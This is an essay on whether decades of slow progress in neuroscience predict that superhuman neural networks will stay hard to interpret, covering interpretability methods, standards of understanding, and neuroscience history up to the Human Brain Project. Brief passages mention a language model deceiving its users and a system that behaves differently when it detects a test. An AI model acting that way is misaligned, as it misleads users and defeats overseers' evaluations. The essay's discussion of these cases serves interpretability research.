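# Slow progress in neuroscience as evidence about interpreting superhuman neural networks

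## The argument from slow neuroscience, and the terms it uses

The argument from slow neuroscience uses the history of brain research to predict how research on artificial intelligence (AI) will go. Thousands of neuroscientists have studied brains for decades and can explain them only in part. Artificial neural networks, the programs at the heart of current AI systems, resemble brains in some ways, and some of them now outperform the best people at particular tasks. Some people conclude that these networks will resist understanding in the same way. Others reply that a researcher can read and change every number inside an artificial network and copy the network without limit, and that nobody can do this with a brain. AI companies draw the comparison too. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, likens the mystery of how such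 models work to that of the human brain, which neuroscientists are far from fully understanding.

### Brains, networks and interpretability

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires, or sends out a brief electrical pulse, when those signals add up to enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

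Even the number of neurons in a human brain is uncertain. The usual figure is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared studies and found estimates ranging from 61 to 99 billion. This makes the number of synapses, often given as 100 trillion, uncertain too. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes how researchers can estimate it by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the product to avoid counting each synapse twice.

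An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Suppose two inputs have the values 1 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −3, and the rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the unit passes on 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the unit passes on 0. The negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory synapse. The units' values while the network processes an input are called its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) explains that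 language models are networks of this kind that work on strings of numbers representing words. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* that a modern system has millions of units and trillions of weights.

Programmers arrange the units, gather data and choose a measure of error, but they don't set those weights by hand. A training algorithm repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts to reduce the error. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, in which a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He borrows a saying from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that these systems are grown more than they are built. The developers end up with a working program that they can't explain. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*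 (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the network's algorithms from its parts and their connections. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that represent something, such as a car or a language, and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. Amodei gives an early example in which the car detector in an image network draws on wheel detectors that respond to the area below the car.

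In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces by translating a programmer's readable text. But a trained network was never translated from readable text, so there is no guarantee that a readable version exists to recover.

### The premises and two possible conclusions

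A superhuman network is one that outperforms the best people at the task in question. Applied to such networks, the argument runs:

1. Long and skilled work has given only a partial understanding of brains.
2. Whatever caused this also affects artificial neural networks.
3. Exceeding human ability makes a network no easier to understand.
4. So the interpretability of superhuman networks will stay partial.

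Neuroscientists mostly acknowledge that they understand brains only in part. In *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a London research institute, put that question to twelve researchers. Megha Sehgal answered that the field barely understands how a single neuron computes. Arjun Bharioke said there are no general rules for guessing what a given circuit of neurons will do. Peter Dayan saw essentially no chance of complete understanding but hoped for models good enough to guide psychiatric treatment. These are opinions, and they depend on how much each researcher thinks understanding requires.

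Not everyone agrees that neuroscience has progressed slowly. Beren Millidge, who has worked in the field, thinks that knowledge of the brain has improved vastly in twenty years, at a decent rate for a science. Millidge wrote this in a November 2022 comment on Peter Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, which presents a failed brain-simulation project as a warning for AI.

Most of the dispute is about whether artificial networks share the obstacles to understanding brains. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah describes abandoning the view that the two are only superficially alike, after studies of artificial networks kept turning up things that neuroscientists had already found in brains. That makes shared obstacles more plausible but doesn't establish them, because an obstacle might come from living tissue and the difficulty of measuring it, rather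 than from what the tissue computes.

The premise about superhuman ability is modest, since it requires only that greater ability not make a network easier to understand. But the argument needs it, because a network might have become superhuman by finding simpler principles than people use. Slow progress in neuroscience would then be a poor guide to how hard the network is to interpret.

The argument has two versions, whose conclusions differ greatly in strength. The stronger conclusion is that people cannot understand superhuman neural networks at all. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports two arguments for it. The first is that quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will be the least interpretable. The second is that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are of no use to anyone. Potts replies that neural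 networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed, so they should be much easier to understand than organisms, and that biologists seem undaunted by organisms. Amodei and Olah's account of training contradicts part of this reply. People design the arrangement of units and the training procedure, but not the mechanisms that training produces, which are what interpretability has to explain.

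The weaker conclusion is that understanding will come too late to matter. Amodei feared this in a 2025 essay that rejected the strong conclusion. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Two leading teams have since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) described a turn by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both moves fit the weaker conclusion. They are weak evidence for the strong one, because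 a team may put urgent work first without thinking its older goal impossible. Lindsey's stated reasons include a growing need to catch and investigate misbehaviour in current models.

### Three explanations of the slowness

Whether the obstacles in neuroscience also apply to neural networks depends on what they are. The access explanation is that neuroscience is slow because brains are hard to observe and manipulate. Mark Humphries gives a physical example in *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter. Suppose a causal account of behaviour required recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons individually while stimulating another large set, and only light could do both. Tissue scatters light, which blurs the signal, and using more light produces more heat, which itself starts or stops neurons firing. Researchers might then know exactly what they needed to measure but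 be unable to measure it.

The methods explanation attributes slow progress in neuroscience to inadequate concepts and analyses, regardless of the data. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that brain recording has advanced greatly in the past decade, while a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour remains elusive. If limited access to the brain were the only problem, better recordings should have helped more, although recordings from living brains are still far from complete. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools quickly find what researchers are looking for. Neuroscientists are also still discussing how best to compare two sets of neural signals, according to a neuroscientist's conference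 report, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

According to the complexity explanation, neuroscience is slow because brains have no description short enough for people to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so reducing them to an explanation that a person can hold in mind, perhaps a kilobyte, means compressing them by a factor of at least a billion. They argue that if such a short description captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller.

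### What full access gives researchers

People who expect artificial networks to be easier than brains usually begin with access. Olah listed these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021):

1. Researchers can record the response of every unit to any number of inputs, without noise.
2. They have the weights as well as the connectome.
3. Weight-tying, which forces many units to share the same weights, leaves far fewer distinct units to study.
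4. Feature visualization, which builds an input from random noise so as to excite a chosen unit, shows what causes that unit to respond.
5. Researchers can ablate (silence) units, set them to chosen activations or edit single weights.
6. Different groups can study the very same network.
7. As a bonus, the work raises fewer moral worries than experiments on animals.

Millidge's comment of November 2022 overlaps with this list and adds the history of the network:

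1. Researchers know the model's exact computational graph, meaning every operation and how the operations connect.
2. They know the exact learning algorithm.
3. They know the exact training data.
4. They can experiment on copies of one model, where neuroscientists must use different animals with different lives.
5. They can read all weights and activations at once, with perfect accuracy.
6. They can make any intervention, as precisely as they like.

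Millidge argues that, in practice, interpretability research is orders of magnitude faster than neuroscience. An interpretability researcher can load a model, change something, look at many outputs and repeat, whereas a neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes and get noisy data from a small sample. Some AI researchers lack part of this access, because companies often don't release the weights and training data of their best models.

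Some of Olah's items concern more than access. Feature visualization is a method, and weight-tying reduces complexity by leaving fewer things to explain. Olah counts about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, against roughly 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A reduction on that scale comes from applying the same detector at every position in an image, and it doesn't necessarily extend to other network designs.

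Otherwise the lists address only the access explanation, not the other two. If neuroscientists lack the right concepts, people who borrow those concepts to study artificial networks will lack them too, however good their data. If a system has no short description, even a perfect record of its activity is only a long description. Nanda said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that researchers can follow every step of a neural network's arithmetic and still not know what it means. The blog post *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution* (2026) argues that sharper instruments alone will not explain the brain, given that perfect resolution has left AI models a black box. This argument is reasonable but limited, because mechanistic interpretability is little more than a decade old and its unfinished state is weaker evidence than the longer record of neuroscience.

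Humphries makes the same point with a calculation. Complete understanding of the brain requires that the relevant knowledge be finite, accessible and understandable. Even if each condition has a probability of 0.79, the chance of all three is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49. For an artificial network, one can set the probability of accessibility to 1, but the chance of all three rises only to 0.62. These probabilities are arbitrary, and multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent.

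### How little slow progress can settle

A second calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how well slow progress in neuroscience can distinguish between the three explanations. They are treated as exclusive, although in reality they may all be partly true, and each starts with a probability of one third. The probability of slow progress is set at 0.8 under the access explanation, 0.8 under the methods explanation and 0.9 under the complexity explanation. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.267, 0.267 and 0.300. Dividing these by their sum, 0.833, gives final probabilities of 0.32 for access, 0.32 for methods and 0.36 for complexity.

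Each explanation is meant to account for the slow progress, so each predicts it. Decades of slow progress are therefore only weak evidence for any one explanation over the others.

A system that researchers can observe and alter completely is far more informative, because the access explanation predicts that they will come to understand it. Let the probability that such a system stays obscure be 0.1 under the access explanation, 0.8 under the methods explanation and 0.9 under the complexity explanation. Starting from the results above, one case of either kind gives:

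| Explanation | After slow progress alone | If a full-access system stays obscure | If researchers come to understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Methods | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Complexity | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Olah used artificial networks as a test of this kind in a 2026 keynote to neuroscientists. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, Olah said that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot figure out the models probably cannot figure out the brain either.

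If researchers have full access to a system and still fail to understand it, the methods and complexity explanations remain close in probability, at 0.42 and 0.53 in the example. To separate them, researchers need a system with a ground truth, an independently known correct answer they can use to check a method's findings. If they apply their usual analyses to a system with a short, known description, such as a simple microprocessor, and miss that description, the analyses are at fault.

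## What it means to understand a brain or a neural network

People can understand the brain in different ways. A psychiatrist may know how to treat an illness, an engineer how to build a substitute for a damaged part, and a theorist how that part computes. The argument from slow neuroscience may hold for one kind of understanding and fail for another.

### Five standards, tried on a pocket calculator

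*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes three standards for understanding a system. The first comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether a biologist could fix a radio and held that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. The second is to describe a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. Some neuroengineers are attempting this for sensory and memory systems. The third comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who proposed explaining a system at three levels, now usually called Marr's levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

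Two simpler standards are prediction, or saying what the system will do, and control, or making it do what one chooses. A person can meet some of the five standards and fall far short of others. An example is the owner of a pocket calculator who knows arithmetic but no electronics.

| Standard | What the owner must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the display will show | Mostly passes |
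| Control | Make the display show a chosen number | Passes |
| Repair | Get a broken calculator working | Fails, except for a flat battery |
| Replacement | Specify a substitute for the adding circuit | Fails |
| Marr: computational level | State the problem it solves | Passes |
| Marr: algorithmic level | Describe its procedure | Fails |
| Marr: implementation level | Explain how its parts carry out the procedure | Fails |

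The calculator's owner correctly predicts that 7 × 8 will give 56. But if the owner divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3, many cheap calculators show 0.9999999 instead of 1, because they keep only a few digits and store one third as 0.3333333. Knowing the problem a device solves is enough to predict its output when it works properly, but predicting its errors takes some knowledge of the algorithm. People who worry about AI most want to foresee its errors.

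An engineer could replace the adding circuit without learning how it adds, by building a substitute from a complete table of its inputs and outputs. Some adding circuits pass each carried digit along from right to left, while others work out the carries in advance, and both give the same sums.

### Prediction without running a copy

Engineers can meet several of these standards for an artificial network without explaining how it works. Anyone with the weights can predict the network's output by running a copy. Engineers can often control or repair its behaviour with more training, and they can replace any part with a duplicate. People who expect superhuman networks to be hard to understand must therefore have a stricter standard in mind.

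In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) borrow a test from physics, by which people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Gao and Ganguli would not say that anyone understood how a behaviour arises if the only way to predict it were to simulate a detailed brain circuit. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) uses a similar test from Henk de Regt, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. An oracle that provided nothing but perfect predictions would fail this test. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a model that baffles one generation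 might be intelligible to the next.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a more practical definition, in which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Prediction and control count as understanding only if they come from knowing the mechanisms. A partial explanation can meet this standard for one goal but not another. So even if the interpretability of superhuman networks stays partial, as the argument concludes, it could still be enough to find a particular fault.

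### Marr's levels for artificial networks

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers study artificial networks as neuroscientists study brains, at all three of Marr's levels, with different tools for each. Its illustrations include a calculator and Marr's own example of a cash register, which he used to show that the computational level covers both what a system does and why. Examining the gears of a cash register would not reveal why it adds prices. It does so because addition follows the rules of fair exchange, under which the order of the goods does not affect the bill and returning an item cancels its price.

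He and colleagues argue that interpretability research neglects the computational level, and they use deception to illustrate all three levels. For a language model that misleads its users, the computational question is what problem deception solves for the model, and in which situations. The algorithmic question is how the model represents the truth and chooses a different output. At the implementation level, researchers look for the units and weights that do this. An answer at one level doesn't settle the others. For example, units that activate whenever a model states a falsehood might be part of a mechanism for deceiving people, or they might only respond to topics on which the training data contained many mistakes.

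The proposal is useful for stating what a finding explains, but the computational level is harder to identify in a trained network than in a calculator. A calculator's designers chose the problem it solves, whereas a language model's developers choose a training objective, such as predicting the next word, and the network may learn to solve many other problems to meet it.

### Describing a network by how people made it

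Another response is to describe how a network is produced instead of describing the trained network itself. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result consists of millions of weights. They argue that, for now, people understand such a network best through its architecture (the arrangement of its units), its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how the weights change).

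Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a system can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go. People have tried for centuries to distil it into instruction books and have mostly failed, because the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than a Go program, since most of what such systems learn comes from a complicated world. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A learner has to store these facts because they can't be derived from a principle.

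Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to brains. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits of information, much of it redundant, which limits how complicated the inherited rules for building a brain can be. This limit does not apply to what a person learns, so they suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. They also doubt that a brain can be summarised the way temperature and pressure summarise a gas, without tracking every atom. Their reason is that gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

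The recipe for a network meets some of the five standards and not others. With it, engineers can build another network of the same kind and predict roughly what a change in training will do. But they can't use it to predict how a particular network will respond to an unusual input, or to find which of the network's parts is at fault when it goes wrong. If they repeat the training from different random starting weights, they get a network with different weights, and perhaps different errors. To judge whether a network is safe to use, people usually need to know about that particular network.

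Lillicrap and Kording also say that any better description should let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. This is a demanding test, and an explanation could fall well short of it and still expose a dangerous mechanism. They allow that people may eventually understand trained networks, and that brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. They suggest that researchers might try to prove that a short description is impossible, but they do not treat this as established.

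### Whether predicting brain activity explains it

A foundation model of the brain is a large artificial network trained on many recordings of brain activity to predict further activity. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Some of the builders expect prediction to lead to understanding. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a predictive model that will deepen fundamental understanding of the brain and guide treatment. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether explanation requires modelling the body.

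*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same internal representations. If brains also converged on exactly the same representations, neuroscientists could simply wait for better AI. The paper treats convergence as the default and argues that the places where brains and networks differ deserve study. Artificial networks account for only about half of the variation in neurons' responses in high-level visual cortex, and that figure has hardly moved in ten years. Vision networks that classify more than about 70% of test images correctly tend to match these neurons less well than less accurate networks do. On this view, a model's failed predictions can be as informative as its successes, because they point to something particular about brains.

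The case for including the body is that the brain contributes little to some behaviour. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock, moved entirely by the water and the mechanics of its body. A model could learn to predict or produce swimming in a way unrelated to how a living fish's brain controls it.

A prediction can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising levels of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal. The drug can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might use a patient's headaches to predict that the symptoms will improve. If the patient took a painkiller, the headaches would stop but the symptoms would still improve, and the prediction would fail.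 The essay links explanation to predictions that stay accurate under such interventions, and adds that researchers still have to measure and manipulate the parts to find the mechanism.

An experiment with simulated planets shows the same gap in a case where the true law is known. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tens of millions of orbits generated from Newton's laws. As The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts, the network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces between the bodies, it produced a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. It had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits it had seen. This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the true law,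 though it doesn't show that networks never learn it.

Control is a stricter test than prediction. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Prince, Wang and colleagues note that hundreds of different models predict visual neurons' responses equally well. They used leading models to create images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 chosen firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. Models that had predicted equally well gave different results on this test. But successful control doesn't require an explanation either. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used artificial networks that are themselves hard to interpret to design subtle changes to images, which imposed chosen patterns of activity on neurons high in the visual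 system of macaques.

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists often have to trade understanding for accuracy. A 1986 algorithm for decoding a monkey's intended arm movements from its motor cortex assumed that each neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve that peaks at one preferred direction, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Scientists now think both assumptions are false, but the algorithm was easy to understand and stayed in use for nearly three decades. Later algorithms decode movement more accurately but are harder to understand.

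Predictive models can still help with explanation. A good enough one would let researchers run experiments that they can't run on a living brain, and The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that such models could also guide treatments that nobody fully understands. But researchers would then have to explain the model. Unlike the brain, it would be easy to observe, so limited access would no longer explain slow progress.

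### Whether people ask more of AI than of each other

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the demand for mechanistic understanding is a double standard. Employers choose people for high-stakes jobs by their behaviour, not by brain scans, and doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work. If the paper is right, people could rely on superhuman networks without understanding their mechanisms, so the argument from slow neuroscience could matter much less than it seems, even if it is sound.

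The premise about people is largely true, even in psychiatry. Cohen and Halassa (2026), in *The brain is overrated, part 2*, report that thirty years of research costing billions have not produced a scan that can diagnose depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Psychiatrists still rely on structured interviews to diagnose patients and choose their treatment.

The paper also claims that brains and AI systems are similar enough to be evaluated by the same standard, citing a correlation of 0.79 between brains and language models on next-word prediction. But Mineault's figures for vision show no sign of convergence, and *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study in which language models organised meaning differently from people when it depended on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

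As an alternative, the paper proposes a benchmark that compares methods of any kind by how well they predict a model's behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings. A pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Forecasts based on the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104 on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's activations, scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance. The result is a good reason for caution about probes but only weak evidence about mechanistic understanding, because a probe can find activations that correlate with an answer without identifying the mechanism that produces it.

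The obvious reply to the charge of a double standard is that people have a long record of behaviour and a shared biology. An employer who hires a surgeon knows how surgeons have behaved for generations, and doctors who prescribe lithium know how it has affected many earlier patients. Shared biology makes those records informative about the next surgeon or patient. People also perform robustly even in conditions far from their earlier experience, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. A newly trained network has a short record, and the records of other networks may not apply to it.

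If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases, provided the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use it. The figure no longer applies when conditions change, or when the system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently. Knowledge of the mechanism could help in those cases. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, argue that interpretability can detect subtly faulty mechanisms that make a model's outputs unreliable, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, go further and argue that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole.

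The reply justifies asking for more evidence about a new network than about a new surgeon. It doesn't show that the extra evidence must be mechanistic, since longer and more varied testing would also help. The case for looking inside a network is strongest where tests least resemble real use, and a network that outperforms every human expert may often be used in situations unlike its tests.

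## What neuroscience has and has not explained since the 1950s

The argument's first premise is that long and skilled work has given only a partial understanding of brains. Neuroscientists can explain some parts of the nervous system well enough to calculate how those parts will behave, but for other parts they don't yet agree on what sort of explanation to look for.

### Three successes

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve fibre carries an impulse. They studied a fibre from the squid that is up to a millimetre thick, wide enough to thread a wire along the inside. During an impulse, the voltage across the fibre's membrane drives currents through it, and the currents in turn change the voltage, all within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage at a chosen value while the experimenter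 measures the current. By removing sodium from the surrounding seawater, they could separate the current carried by sodium from the current carried by potassium. They summarised the results in an equation:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the external current. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. In each, g is the maximum conductance and E is the voltage at which the current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how open the membrane is. A rise in voltage quickly raises m, so sodium rushes in and pushes the voltage higher still. h then falls more slowly and shuts the sodium out, while n rises and lets potassium leave, which lowers the voltage again. The powers make the opening abrupt. For example, when n goes from 0.5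 to 0.9, n⁴ goes from about 0.06 to 0.66.

Huxley solved the equations on a hand-cranked calculator and got an impulse of the right shape that travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured 21.2. This was a real test because the equations were based on measurements of membrane held at fixed voltages, where no impulse can occur. The fourth power in the potassium equation also suggested that four separate things must move before potassium can pass. Decades later, biologists found that the potassium channel consists of four subunits.

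David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Spots of light had little effect on many cells. One cell fired vigorously when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint moving line on the cat's retina, but only if the line lay at a certain angle. Hubel and Wiesel later described simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at one angle in one place, and complex cells, which respond most strongly to one angle even if the edge or bar shifts position. In 1962 they proposed that a simple cell receives signals from several cells that each respond to a small round patch of the visual field, and that these patches lie in a row. A bar along the row excites all of these cells together, whereas a bar across it excites only one or two. Later recordings from connected pairs of cells supported this arrangement. Kunihiko Fukushima copied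 the sequence of simple and complex cells in the neocognitron, a 1980 forerunner of today's image-recognition networks.

But how cells respond to bars explains only part of how the visual cortex works. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that neuroscientists understood only 10 to 20% of how this first visual area works under normal conditions. They based this rough estimate on the share of its cells that experiments had characterised and the share of those cells' responses that models could predict. V1 is one of the most studied areas of the cortex, and they made the estimate more than forty years after the first discovery.

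The third success is an explanation of how a fruit fly keeps track of the direction it is facing. In the 1990s theorists studying rats proposed that neurons could do this if they acted as a ring in which each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest. Only one bump of activity can survive in such a ring, and its position represents the animal's heading. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain while the fly walked on a floating ball with its head held still under a microscope. The bump moved round the ring as the fly turned, even in darkness, when the fly had only its own movements to go by.

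Two teams reported in 2017 how the bump moves. A second group of neurons receives the bump's position and sends it back to the ring shifted one step to the left or right. When the fly turns, the neurons for that direction become more active and move the bump. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, and the original bump died out as a new one formed there, as the theory predicts. This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels: the problem (knowing one's heading), the procedure (shifting a single bump) and the cells that do this.

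All three explanations correctly predicted something not used to build them. Each also covers only a small part of the nervous system. One concerns a patch of membrane, another an early stage of vision, and the last a few dozen neurons and their partners, in a structure whose job researchers could identify from its behaviour.

### What is still missing

Nothing comparable exists for the cortex as a whole, the outer layer of the brain that contributes to perception, planning and language. Vernon Mountcastle suggested in 1978 that every area of the cortex carries out the same basic operation, because the tissue looks broadly similar from one area to the next. Neuroscientists have proposed several candidates for this operation, including predictive coding, in which each area predicts the signals arriving from the area below and passes on only the errors. None of the candidates is generally accepted.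 Researchers also still debate whether brains compute at all, as two neuroscientists and a philosopher do in The Transmitter's podcast episode *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

Memory is a similar case. Since 1973, when Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of activity can strengthen synapses for hours, neuroscientists have learned a great deal about how synapses change. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse learned to fear a box where it received shocks. When the researchers later activated those neurons with light, the mouse froze in a box where it had never been shocked. The experiment identified cells that can trigger a memory, but it did not show how their connections specify its content, and nobody can tell what an animal remembers by examining its synapses. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues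 surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter.

Most psychiatric drugs began as chance discoveries. In the early 1950s, doctors noticed that a tuberculosis drug improved patients' moods, and the first antipsychotic emerged from research on anaesthesia. Researchers usually know which molecules a drug acts on, but not how that action relieves the illness. Common antidepressants block the reabsorption of serotonin, a signalling chemical, within hours, yet patients often take weeks to improve. In Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram calls the drugs for mental disorders "largely empirical".

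### Decoding speech without explaining it

Some recent treatments also work without a full explanation, but they were designed rather than found by luck. A brain-computer interface, for example, records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes one that restored communication to a 45-year-old man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles.

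Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of the man's cortex that controls speech movements. As he tried to speak, an artificial network estimated every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 basic sounds of English he was attempting. Language models then turned the sounds into likely words, and a computer spoke them in a voice resembling his own before the illness. On the second day of use, the system got 90.2% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With more training data it reached 97.5%, and the man conversed at roughly 32 words a minute.

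The electrodes sampled a tiny fraction of the man's neurons. The decoder had to reliably link their activity to the sounds he attempted, and part of its accuracy came from the language models' predictions of which words were likely to come next. It did not need an explanation of how a brain chooses what to say or assembles a sentence. Such implants may also help answer those questions, since people use them for years. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) describes long-term implants as an opportunity to study how speech arises in everyday life.

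### The Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt to explain the whole brain was the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. It grew out of the Blue Brain Project, which Markram founded in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat cortex. As Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) recounts, Markram told a TED audience in 2009 that a simulation of the whole human brain was possible within ten years, and that a hologram would then come to talk to them. He also raised the prospect of simulated drug trials, a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease and robots with cognitive skills.

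The Human Brain Project's planned cost was €1.19 billion over ten years (Bio-IT World, *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists*, 2014). It eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU (Scientific American, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, 2023).

In 2014, early in the Human Brain Project, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies abilities such as memory and language, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which criticised the project's narrow approach, governance and lack of openness. They wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers if the Commission could not arrange a transparent review,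 and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding unless the Commission acted. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

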